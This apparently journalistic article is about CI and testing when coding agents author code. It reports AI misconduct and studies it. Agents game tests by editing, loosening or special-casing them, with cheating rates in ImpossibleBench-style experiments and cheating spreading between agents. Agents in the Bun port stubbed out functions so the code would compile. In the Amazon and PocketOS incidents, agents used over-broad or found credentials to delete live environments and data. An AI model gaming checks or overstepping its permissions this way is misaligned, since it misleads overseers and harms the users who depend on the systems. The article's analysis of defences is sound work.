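Galbraith, whose company Depot sells faster CI, attributes this to a dozen changes, most of them mundane. Jobs download only the part of the repository they need. The machines start with common dependencies already installed. Linear divides the tests more evenly, so that one slow group doesn't hold up the rest, and has moved non-essential jobs out of the checks that block a merge. It also removed some caching that was slowing jobs down.

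Two items on the list make testing faster but slightly less thorough. Linear now loads a snapshot of the database structure instead of replaying old, unchanged migrations (the scripts that built it step by step), so an ordinary run no longer checks that the old scripts still work in sequence. It also lets eligible tests share loaded code and any data that code holds in memory. A value left behind by one test can then change the result of another, a common cause of flaky tests. The risk depends on how strictly Linear decides which tests are eligible.

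### False failures and the agents that believe them

As a test suite grows, more sound changes fail because of flaky tests, even if each test is as reliable as before. Suppose a suite has 2,000 tests, and each fails falsely once in 10,000 runs, which most teams would consider very reliable. A sound change then has a 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%, chance of passing every test, so 18% of sound changes fail. With 500 tests, 5% would fail. A team that quadruples its suite, as Linear did, can therefore more than triple its false alarms.

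The share of red results that point to a real fault depends on how many changes are faulty. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and the tests catch them all. Of the 950 sound changes, 172 also turn red. Fewer than a quarter of the red results then point to a real fault, so anyone who treats every red result as a fault will mostly be looking for bugs that don't exist.

Danjou's figures from Mergify show the same effect. About 15% of failures on pull-request branches come from flaky tests. On the main branch, where the code has already passed once and few real faults remain, roughly 90% of failures are transient, caused by things like network time-outs and resource limits.

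Programmers learn which tests are unreliable and rerun them when they fail. Danjou describes a session in which Claude Code hit a flaky integration test, attributed the failure to its own change, and added an error handler that the code didn't need. The next CI run hit a different flaky test, and the agent tried to fix that too. After four rounds and forty minutes of computing, it had found no real bugs and had introduced two regressions. Danjou ended the session and reran CI on the code, which passed the first time.

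Mistaken repairs are a bigger problem than the wasted computing. In the shop, a harmless time-out in a payment test could lead an agent to add an automatic retry to the payment code, and some customers would then pay twice. The tests would probably pass after the change because the time-out was random, so the agent could reasonably report that the repair worked.

Automatically rerunning failed tests removes most false alarms. If failures are independent, the chance that any of the 2,000 tests fails falsely twice in a row is about 1 in 50,000. But failures often aren't independent (a network outage lasts longer than a retry), and retries also hide real faults that are intermittent. If a change introduces a timing bug that makes a test fail half the time, a single run catches it 50% of the time, but with a retry the test has to fail twice, so CI catches the bug only 25% of the time. Danjou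 wants the CI system to keep each test's history and determine which failures are reliable, instead of leaving every agent to work it out. That seems right, though a test known to be flaky can also fail because of a real bug, which CI will miss if it ignores that test's failures.

Investigating failures takes time even when everyone suspects the test is at fault. Mendral, a vendor that studied CI at the analytics company PostHog, counted 221 parallel jobs for each commit. About 14% of the computing went to failures and cancellations, some of which must have caught real faults, and 3.5% of all jobs were reruns. Mendral considers the computing less of a problem than the time spent as one person after another opens the logs to find out whether their own change broke something.

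Some false failures aren't random. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a night spent trying to merge about a dozen pull requests for Zabriskie, a social app for live-music fans. Agents had written the test suite, and nobody was responsible for the test data. CI failed 49 times for reasons unrelated to the pull requests and used up roughly 90% of a $200 quota. Rerunning tests doesn't help when the test data are brittle, because the tests fail in the same way each time until somebody repairs the data.

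When a measurement is too noisy to judge changes by, a team can use a more stable one. In August 2026 Anthropic's engineers had Claude speed up the claude.ai website, but elapsed time varied too much between runs to show whether a change should pass. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that Claude switched to counts that are the same on every run, such as the number of processor instructions. CI then rejected any change that pushed the count back up. The count is only a proxy for speed and isn't proportional to it. On one heavily used piece of code, 48% fewer instructions cut elapsed time by 78%. A change that runs fewer instructions but waits longer for the network would still pass.

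### Merge queues and where they stop working

Two changes can each pass perfectly reliable tests and still break the product when combined. Suppose one agent renames `checkNote` to `validateNote` and updates every place that uses it. Another agent, working from an older copy of the code, adds a gift-message box that calls `checkNote`. The edits are in different files, so the version-control system reports no conflict, and each change passes its tests. After both merge, the gift-message box calls a function that no longer exists.

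A merge queue prevents this by having CI test each change on top of the main branch and all the changes ahead of it in line. Only changes that pass can merge, so the main branch always passes the tests, though it may still have faults they don't catch. The queue limits how fast changes can merge. If a check takes ten minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge at most 144 changes a day.

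Mitchell Hashimoto, a founder of the software company HashiCorp, doubts that merge queues can still work if the number of changes grows a hundredfold or thousandfold. Danjou, in *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, replies that this is true only of the simplest queues, and that a queue can be fast and parallel. One of the two main methods is to test a batch of changes together and merge them all if they pass. The other is to overlap the test runs, so that the queue tests the first change, the first two and the first three at the same time, on the assumption that the changes ahead will pass.

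*Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*, an article on a French developer site, gives an average of about 2,500 merges a day at Anthropic in May 2026 and more than 30,000 in September. At 30,000 a day, a change arrives every 2.9 seconds, so about 208 arrive during a single ten-minute check. If 1% of changes are faulty and those 208 are tested as one batch, the batch has only a 12% chance of containing no fault. When a batch fails, the queue can find a faulty change by testing half the batch, then half of the failing half, and so on. Finding one faulty change this way takes up to eight more rounds, or 80 minutes, during which nearly 1,700 new changes arrive.

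Overlapping runs have the same weakness. If the first change fails, every run behind it has to start again because it included that change. The last of the 208 has about a one in eight chance that nothing ahead of it fails. Flaky tests would cause even more restarts, because at a false-failure rate of 18%, about one in every five or six sound changes would fail and force the runs behind it to start again.

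A much smaller project can also run out of testing capacity. Danjou's *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* describes how the programmer Steve Yegge runs about forty agents around the clock on an online game. They produce roughly 175 commits a day, and a build takes half an hour, so 48 builds can run one after another each day. With batches of ten, those builds could cover 480 commits if they all passed. The queue still grew to 166, presumably because failed batches used up builds. Yegge abandoned the queue, and now puts 120 to 150 commits on the main branch at once and sends agents to repair whatever breaks.

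Danjou accepts the arithmetic but thinks Yegge gave up the wrong thing. While a change is still in the queue, a failure can be traced to a particular agent with a goal and a plan. After 150 changes have merged, those agents have finished, and the repair crew has to reconstruct what all of them were trying to do. This is a good point, but Danjou overstates it by saying that the connection is gone for good. Version control still records who changed which line, and a team that keeps written plans and decision logs, as OpenAI's does, can give them to the agent that makes the repair. Danjou would prefer a queue that keeps the main branch working and is also where failures get sorted out, but says nobody has built one yet.

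### Testing after the merge

Anthropic had trouble supplying its CI jobs with code. Git gives every user a full copy of the repository, including its history. At Anthropic, the history of the main branch is almost 100 GB, and CI jobs fetch the code about 25 million times a day, or more than 800 times for every change that merges. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, quotes the company's estimate that fetching the code naively would move over 600 petabytes a day. Anthropic relied on several hundred internal mirrors of the repository until they became hard to run.

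In October 2026 it announced that it had replaced Git with its own system, Scion. Seven people built it, along with a code-review tool and half a dozen related systems, and moved the company over in five months. Scion is designed for users that are always connected, and nearly all of its users are agents and automated jobs. The servers keep the history and do the merging, and each job fetches only the files it reads. Fetching code for a CI job now takes seconds instead of minutes, which freed 25% of CI's processor capacity.

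Faster fetching doesn't help with the merge queue. A merge queue has to keep the main branch from changing between the test and the merge. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, Anthropic found that locking the whole repository doesn't work when thousands of changes merge in parallel. Hundreds or thousands can merge while one set of tests is running. Anthropic therefore focused on automatic tests that run after changes merge and before anyone deploys them. When merged changes conflict, Claude resolves the conflicts.

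Tests now keep faulty versions out of production rather than out of the main branch. This can protect customers as well as before, provided that Anthropic deploys only versions that have passed. However, the company can no longer be sure that the main branch works at any given moment. An agent starting a task may copy a version that contains somebody else's fault. The failing test will look to the agent much like a flaky one, and may likewise lead it to "repair" code that was fine. Finding the cause is also harder, because by the end of a ten-minute test run the main branch has about 200 newer changes on top of the faulty version, and a few of them may depend on it.

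Google tests code at a large scale in cycles that run after submission. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* explains that as these cycles get longer, they delay the discovery of breakages in the main repository. To find breakages sooner without extra machines, the paper describes adding cycles in which a machine-learning system picks the tests most likely to reveal a new breakage, so that those run first. It evaluates this method on three months of Google's production data.

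Another company can copy Anthropic's order of steps only if two conditions hold. First, merging and deploying must be separate. If a merge triggers the release, as it does by default on Vercel, a change could reach production before the post-merge tests finish. Second, files that take effect without deployment must still be checked before they merge. A changed CI configuration or a new line in AGENTS.md can influence the next agent's work as soon as it merges, so a test between the main branch and production comes too late.

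Anthropic calls its workload unusual and doesn't recommend Scion as a general replacement for Git, though it expects other companies to meet similar limits within six to twelve months. That forecast looks early for many companies. On Honeycomb's busiest weekdays, 74 ten-minute checks run one after another would take a little over twelve hours, but a queue that tested changes in pairs would finish within a working day. A company at that scale can keep its main branch tested and has little reason to stop.

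### More work started than finished

Faster CI doesn't guarantee that more work gets finished. The best evidence on this comes from CircleCI, which sells CI and so has a lot of data and an interest in what people conclude from it. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, summarises more than 22 million CI workflows (automated sequences of builds and tests) from August 2026. Success rates on main branches have recovered from a five-year low, workflows finish sooner, and teams repair broken main branches faster, even though each workflow now includes more checks.

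The number of workflows active on a typical day has risen by 40% since the first quarter on feature branches, where changes are still in progress, and by 17% on main branches. The median main-branch workflow runs about 1.7 times a day, almost the same as in the second quarter. The busiest 5% run 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times in the previous quarter.

CircleCI suggests that teams are using their new capacity to start more work instead of finishing more, and explains the cost with Little's Law, a result from operations research that holds for any stable system:

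average time to finish = average work in progress ÷ average number finished per week

A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week takes two weeks on average to finish each one. If agents let it work on 40 at once and it still finishes 10 a week, each takes four weeks. No single step has become slower, but each change is in progress for twice as long, so it falls further behind the main branch.

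The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because CircleCI counts workflows rather than unfinished changes. An agent that pushes a branch five times before the tests pass produces more feature-branch activity than a person who pushes twice, even if both changes merge the same afternoon. To show whether changes are going unfinished or agents are just pushing more often, CircleCI would have to track individual changes and report how many remain open and for how long. LinearB's data do suggest a queue at review, where agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long. If review is the bottleneck, buying more CI machines will only get changes into that queue sooner.

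## What a passing test shows when agents write and edit the tests

Extra CI capacity is only useful if a passing result is evidence that the change works, and that depends largely on whether the tests are independent of the change. A test is independent of a change if the change's author didn't write the test and can't edit it. If a colleague wrote the shop's postcode test last year, it is independent of an agent's change today as long as the agent can't edit it, but it isn't independent of the colleague's own changes.

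An agent that misunderstands a requirement will repeat the mistake in the tests it writes. Suppose a courier says notes can be up to 200 characters long but measures the limit in bytes. If the agent counts characters in both the code and the test, the test will pass even though the code can accept a note full of emoji that is over the courier's limit.

Even if a test is independent, an agent that can read it can write code that works only for the test's inputs. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses a stricter arrangement. The agent can read and sometimes edit a scorer in its workspace, but a separate evaluator in an isolated container recomputes the result on data the agent never gets.

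### Four ways to make a failing test pass

Suppose the shop has a test which requires that `checkNote` reject a delivery note of 201 characters, and an agent's pull request makes this edit:

```
  test("note of 201 characters", () => {
-   expect(checkNote("x".repeat(201))).toBe(false);
+   expect(checkNote("x".repeat(201))).toBe(true);
  });
```

If the courier has raised its limit to 250 characters and the shop asked the agent to match it, the edit is correct. If the limit is still 200 and the agent accidentally dropped the length check while tidying the function, the edit hides a bug, and drivers will get notes with the end cut off. CI passes in both cases. A reviewer can tell them apart only by knowing the courier's limit, which the edit doesn't show.

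Updating a test because the requirement changed is ordinary maintenance. An agent can also loosen the test, for example by making it accept any answer from `checkNote`. It can remove the test or mark it as skipped. It can also leave the test unchanged and write code that satisfies only the test, typically by recognising the test's input and returning the expected answer. Researchers call this special-casing, and a reviewer who looks only at changes to test files won't find it.

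### The argument for merging

"The checks pass, so the change may be merged" is a reasonable argument if three things are true:

- The tests express what the team wants.
- The author of the change could not shape them.
- They ran as configured.

All three are often doubtful when an agent is the author, though for different reasons.

### Whether the tests express what the team wants

A test can't detect a fault in code that it never runs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of agents' code the tests run, using AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests from five coding agents. In merged Java pull requests, existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents added. In Python they ran 27.0%, and in nearly two-thirds of the Python pull requests they ran none of the new lines. In some pull requests agents also changed the tests,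 but those changes raised coverage in only 36% of such pull requests in Java and 22.5% in Python.

Error handling was the least tested part of the new code. In Python, 81% of the new lines in blocks that catch errors never ran in any test. The figure for Java was 86%, but from only 43 lines. In the shop, this code handles timeouts from the payment service.

Tests can also go out of date without failing. Suppose the courier lowers its limit from 200 characters to 150. The test with 201 characters still passes, even if the agent forgets to change the code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the new behaviour. An outdated test that passes gives the agent no failure to respond to.

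Some tests are wrong. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that a supposedly sound task from a public benchmark had a test that contradicted the task's description. *SpecGuard* (2026) checks for such contradictions before an agent starts work. A language model translates the description and the tests into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and Lean then tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. When researchers deliberately corrupted the tests, SpecGuard detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts and proved up to 51.1%. The method only helps with written requirements.

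### How often agents change tests in real projects

Agents' pull requests often contain test changes. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that the share of pull requests in the AIDev dataset that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Part of the rise comes from a change in the mix of agents. All 412 pull requests in January came from Devin, and only 34% of Devin's pull requests included test changes in July. By then, 9,089 of the 13,139 pull requests came from Codex. But the share of Codex's pull requests with test changes also rose, from 31% in May to 58% in July, so the change in mix doesn't explain the whole rise.

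Milanese and colleagues examined whether agents treat tests differently from people, using 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java projects up to April 2026. Agents took part in 18,375 of them. Among pull requests of the same size within the same project, the odds of adding tests were about 1.5 times as high when an agent took part. The odds of modifying existing tests were lower (0.70 to 0.76 times), and so were the odds of deleting them (0.51 to 0.77 times). For example, if people delete tests in 10% of their pull requests, an odds ratio of 0.6 would mean that about 6% of pull requests involving agents delete tests.

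The result is evidence against the idea that agents routinely get changes through by deleting tests. But it covers only merged work, so it excludes cases where an agent deleted a failing test and a reviewer rejected the change. Fewer modifications could also mean that more outdated tests stay in place. Cases where agents loosen a test are especially hard to count. When agents modify a test, they are more likely than people to add an assertion (a single check within a test), but Milanese and colleagues point out that an added assertion may be redundant.

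Dipongkor and colleagues found one group in which agents deleted more tests (82) than they added (31). These were Java pull requests whose test changes had not improved coverage, although there was room to improve it. The group contains a few dozen pull requests at most, and deleting a test is right when the feature it tested no longer exists.

### Experiments in which every pass is a violation

Records of real projects rarely show whether an edit to a test was justified. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written task description, so that no honest solution can pass. In an example of the same method from *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), the agent has to write a function that identifies leap years under the Gregorian rule. Four tests agree with the rule,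 but the fifth passes only if the function wrongly identifies 1900 as a leap year.

ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks whose tests conflict with the task description. Some tasks have one altered test, while others have two tests that contradict each other. The instructions say to follow the description over the tests, so an agent should fail the altered test and ideally report the conflict. An agent that passes must have changed the test or written code that violates the description.

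| Study and model | Tasks | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues: GPT-5 | Bugs in real projects, one altered test | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues: GPT-5 | Bugs in real projects, contradictory tests | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues: GPT-5 | Short problems, one altered test | 2.9% |
| Ghosh: Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Short problems, one altered test | 43% |
| Ghosh: Claude Opus 5.5 | Short problems, one altered test | 5.6% |
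| Ghosh: Claude Haiku 5.5 | Short problems, one altered test | 3.3% |

The studies in the table used different prompts and tools, so the table can't show whether models have improved. A comparison by one company is better for that. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. Anthropic has since written that reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly) becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance.

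The method of cheating has changed too. On the tasks with contradictory tests in real projects, the Claude models of 2025 mostly edited the tests, although their instructions forbade it. In Ghosh's main study, all 55 violations by Claude 5.5 models were special cases in the code, and no agent left an edited test behind. In 16 of the 55, the agent wrote the special case before running any test, so repeated failure can't be the whole explanation. Sonnet and Opus never mentioned the special case while working, largely because they wrote almost no text. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents admitted it in all 55 cases. Asking for a report takes little effort, and a team that doesn't ask may never hear about the special case.

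Small changes to a prompt can greatly reduce cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on short problems with contradictory tests fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt included an instruction to stop and explain any flawed test. Ghosh added one sentence at a time to Sonnet's instructions and ran it on the same 60 tasks. Violations fell from 22 to 6 with a notice that the session was recorded, and to 1 with a plain instruction not to special-case tests. Sonnet solved as many of the honest tasks as before.

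A single sentence in the instructions can also make agents more likely to write code to fit a faulty test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with one faulty test and told them not to write code to fit it. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents fitted their code to the faulty test, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The added sentence is almost the same as "the checks pass, so the change may be merged", which suggests that teams should be careful about giving agents that rule as an instruction.

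Cheating also spread between agents. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A special case that reaches the main branch may therefore do damage beyond its own wrong answer, because later agents will read it as accepted work.

These rates show what agents do when they can't find an honest solution, which happens in practice, for example when a test is out of date. Most ordinary tasks have an honest solution, so the rates don't predict how often agents cheat on them.

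### Whether the tests ran as configured

A test run may pass after covering only part of the suite, because of test selection, or after a flaky test is rerun. The agent may also have changed the CI configuration, as happened in about 7% of the pull requests that Ghaleb studied. Reviewers don't seem to apply a consistent standard to pull requests with CI changes. Projects merged 59% of Copilot's pull requests that changed CI and 41% of those that didn't. For Codex, the rates were 77% with CI changes and 83% without.

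An agent can also disable tests by accident. If it moves the shop's tests to a new folder and CI still looks in the old one, some test programs will find nothing to run and report success. A test count like the one in GitLab's sample guard would reveal this, as long as it counts the tests that ran and the pull request can't change the baseline.

### What the existing tests did in the Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript applications. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, another programming language. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes running up to 64 agents at once for 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at API prices. The pull request added just over a million lines, far too many for one person to review closely. Sumner works for Anthropic,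 which bought Bun in December 2025.

The decision to merge depended heavily on tests that existed before the port. They are written in a third language, TypeScript, and Bun runs them, so the same suite could be used to test both versions. Willison (2026), a programmer who comments on AI tools, calls this crucial because the suite could serve as a specification of how Bun should behave. The suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million assertions on one version of Linux. Two days after the first CI run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and on 14 May the suite passed on all six platforms.

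Before merging the port, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running. According to Sumner, none were skipped or deleted. That rules out removal, but ruling out that tests were made less strict would require comparing the test files before and after the port.

The agents did satisfy one check in the wrong way, at the compile stage that came before the tests. When Sumner asked them to get all the parts to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed and tightened the instructions, and the agents stopped doing this within hours. If nobody had noticed, the test suite would probably have caught the stand-ins later, because empty functions fail most tests of what they should do.

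One test failed because the new code was better. The test required Bun to report an error, instead of crashing, when a file contained 25,000 nested tables. The Rust version needed less memory for this, so it read the file successfully and reported no error. The sensible response is to change the test, for example by nesting the tables more deeply.

The suite also missed some regressions. Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed. In one, a line inside an assertion added a file to a list that Bun needs to update a page while a programmer edits it. Zig always runs code inside an assertion, but the Rust equivalent leaves it out of release builds, so the feature worked in debug builds and broke for some users. In another, a temporary value that nobody replaced cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

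Passing the suite was good evidence that the Rust version of Bun behaved like the Zig one, which was the requirement. It didn't show that Bun was free of bugs, since the next release, Bun 1.4.0, fixes 128 that were present in the last Zig version, when the team already used the same suite. Few tasks start with so many tests already written. A new feature, such as the shop's delivery notes, has none until somebody writes them.

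### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing checks whether the tests can catch faults. A tool puts small faults into the code, one at a time, and runs the tests after each. If all the tests still pass, they have missed the fault.

Suppose `checkNote` accepts notes of up to 200 characters, and the shop has two tests for it. One requires it to reject a 201-character note, and the other requires it to accept "Ring twice". An agent then loosens the 201-character test so that it passes whatever `checkNote` returns.

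| Deliberate fault | Original tests | After loosening |
|---|---|---|
| "Less than 200" instead of "at most 200" | missed | missed |
| Limit of 201 instead of 200 | caught | missed |
| Accept every note | caught | missed |
| Reject every note | caught | caught |

The original tests catch three of the four faults, and the shop can catch the fourth by also testing a note of exactly 200 characters. After the agent's edit, the tests catch only one, but CI still shows two passing tests. A team that tracks the share of faults its tests catch can block any change that lowers it.

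The method measures the tests against the code as it stands, so it can miss errors that the code and tests share. If an agent wrongly changes the limit to 250 and adjusts the tests to match, the tests can catch every deliberate fault and still enforce the wrong limit. The method is also slow. Running a whole ten-minute suite for each of a thousand faults would take almost a week of machine time, so teams usually test only the lines that a change touches, using only the tests that run them.

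### Scenarios the agent never sees

If the agent can't read a test, it can't write code for that test's particular input. The shop could keep a few scenarios, written by somebody who knows the business, in a separate repository that the agent can't read. One scenario has a customer order two items, add a note with emoji and then change the delivery address, and checks that the courier's label shows the whole note. CI runs each scenario against the finished build, and the agent sees only whether it passed.

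When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. The agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, probably because tests often specify details that the description omits. If the shop's description doesn't say whether a rejected note should clear the text box, an agent that can't see the test has to guess. Hidden scenarios therefore need a more complete description than visible tests do.

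An agent with enough attempts can also work out what hidden tests check, since every result reveals something about them. When the tests were visible, allowing several submissions with feedback raised, on average across the models, honest success on the tasks from real projects from 80% to 83%, but also cheating on the versions with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

It matters whether the scenarios combine features. *SpecBench* (2026) attributes the problem, in programs of 1,500 to 110,000 lines, to features built in isolation rather than to tampering with tests. A scenario that only adds a note, or only changes an address, would miss a fault that appears when a customer does both.

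### Test files the agent cannot change

The simplest protection is to make existing tests read-only. Zhong and colleagues found that this kept most of the benefit of letting agents see the tests. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) identifies cheating by restoring the original tests and running them on the agent's final code. The shop's CI could do the same by always taking the test files from the main branch instead of the pull request.

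This would have blocked most of the cheating by the Claude models of 2025, but none of the 55 violations in Ghosh's study, because those agents changed only their own code. Correct updates to tests, such as the one to the shop's stored output, must still be possible. The agent could propose the edit to the 201-character test in a separate pull request, and somebody who knows the courier's limit would have to approve it before the new code could pass.

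### A second agent as reviewer

A reviewer that reads the code can find special cases that tests can't. In Ghosh's study, a reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 violations, most of which came from the same model as the reviewer, and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules applied to the record of each run caught 27 of the violations. Vaid's AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but rejection didn't stop cheating from spreading. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's record, 59 also cheated. Longer changes may be harder to judge. The reviewers that Zhong and colleagues tested in 2025 caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but 42–65% in real projects.

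A reviewer that can recognise a cheat may still miss an honest mistake, because it might make the same mistake itself. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of faults. If a second reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first's, together they miss 1%. If both always miss the same faults, they still miss 10%, and the second adds only cost. Two agents based on the same model probably fall somewhere in between. If the author assumed that the courier counts characters, a reviewer trained on the same data may well assume it too.

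In the Bun port, two agents reviewed every change. Each saw the change without the author's reasoning and was told to assume it was wrong. They caught serious faults, including one that would have freed the same memory twice, in code that compiled and looked plausible. But 19 regressions got past both the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, which an author and a reviewer could easily misread in the same way. The 19 regressions alone don't prove that they did, because two independent reviewers would also miss something in a million lines.

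A team can measure this on its own code by planting a few hundred deliberate faults, as in mutation testing, in copies of old pull requests. Two agents based on the author's model would review the copies separately, and the team would count how many faults both miss. It could then repeat the exercise with one reviewer based on another company's model to see whether a different model is worth paying for.

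## Permissions to change live infrastructure

Tests and reviewers can only stop changes submitted to them. An agent with a login to the shop's cloud account can delete a database with one command, without a pull request or a CI run. The outcome depends on what the agent decides and what the cloud provider allows.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why the test copy of the order service can't reach its database. The request covers reading logs and settings, and perhaps correcting a password. But the engineer gives the agent a credential (a password, key or token that proves who is asking) that may permit much more, because the cloud provider checks whether the credential allows an action, not whether the task requires it. If the agent also has a command line and a network connection, it can send any request it can write, using any credential it finds on the machine.

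| Action | Asked for? | Permitted by the engineer's login? | Able to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test service's logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the production database | No | Yes | Yes |
| Point the shop's web address elsewhere | No | No | Yes, with a token left in an old file |

Production databases are at risk whenever an agent inherits the permissions of the person who runs it. An engineer may have got the right to delete them for a migration two years ago, and nobody withdrew it. This has done no harm because the engineer has never wanted to delete them. An agent running under the same login can also delete them but doesn't have the engineer's reasons not to, and the provider can't tell whether a command came from the engineer or the agent.

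Agents also tend to fill gaps in a request with actions nobody asked for. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites Ji and colleagues' finding that coding agents given incomplete instructions for operations work overstepped a limit on their actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

### The outage at Amazon

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to programmers and also uses itself. In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage in one of its two regions in mainland China. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) does not give the exact date.

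The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to GeekWire, these people said engineers had let Kiro make changes, Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* adds that Amazon's AI tools get the same permissions as the person using them, and that these engineers did not need a second person's approval.

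AWS confirmed the outage to Reuters, but Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon describes the interruption as brief, without giving its length, and says no customer inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role (a named set of permissions) broader than expected. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company adds that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

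These accounts can be reconciled. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the employees' account of inherited permissions is consistent with an overly broad role. Amazon hasn't answered the important question of whether an engineer approved the deletion or somebody had configured Kiro not to ask for authorisation.

The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

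### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small American company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane, describes how an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when a credential didn't work. The agent looked for another and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. The agent used it to delete the volume (a virtual disk) that held the production database, apparently to clear the fault. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

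The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page both give that date, and Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) implies that it happened on the Saturday.

They also differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Crane first posted that three months of bookings were gone, because the newest backup the company could find was that old. PocketOS restored that backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's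 *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete. PocketOS therefore seems to have lost no data permanently, but it went about two days without its recent records.

Crane blames Cursor, which advertises protection against destructive commands, and above all Railway, whose programming interface (API) deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. When some people online said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," Information Age reports. That fairly describes how the agent got the token, but an agent has access to any token in a file it can read, whether or not anyone meant to provide it.

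Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API. A support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), shows that Railway had reason to know about this gap. In it, a Railway employee told a customer whose volume was deleted on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, though PocketOS was lucky enough to get a better answer eleven days later.

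Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it "confessed" to guessing that the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because it wrote the explanation afterwards, in reply to an angry customer. As Live Science points out, such systems can produce apologetic text without understanding what they did. The record of the command and the token is much more reliable.

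### Was it "user error, not AI error"?

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. One way to test this is to ask whether each incident would still have happened if a careful person or a fixed script had done the work, or if the credential had been narrower.

Amazon is right that an engineer with Kiro's permissions could have deleted the same environment by hand. But an engineer who knew that customers were using the service would be unlikely to delete its environment as a repair without first working out how long it would take to rebuild. At PocketOS, a careful person would have asked a colleague for the right test password. Even a careless person would probably have used Railway's dashboard, which asked for confirmation and kept the deleted volume for 48 hours.

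A script that adds and removes domains could have used PocketOS's token for years without harm, because nobody would have told it to delete anything else. People can check a script for disastrous commands before running it, but they can't do this with an agent, because it chooses its commands as it goes.

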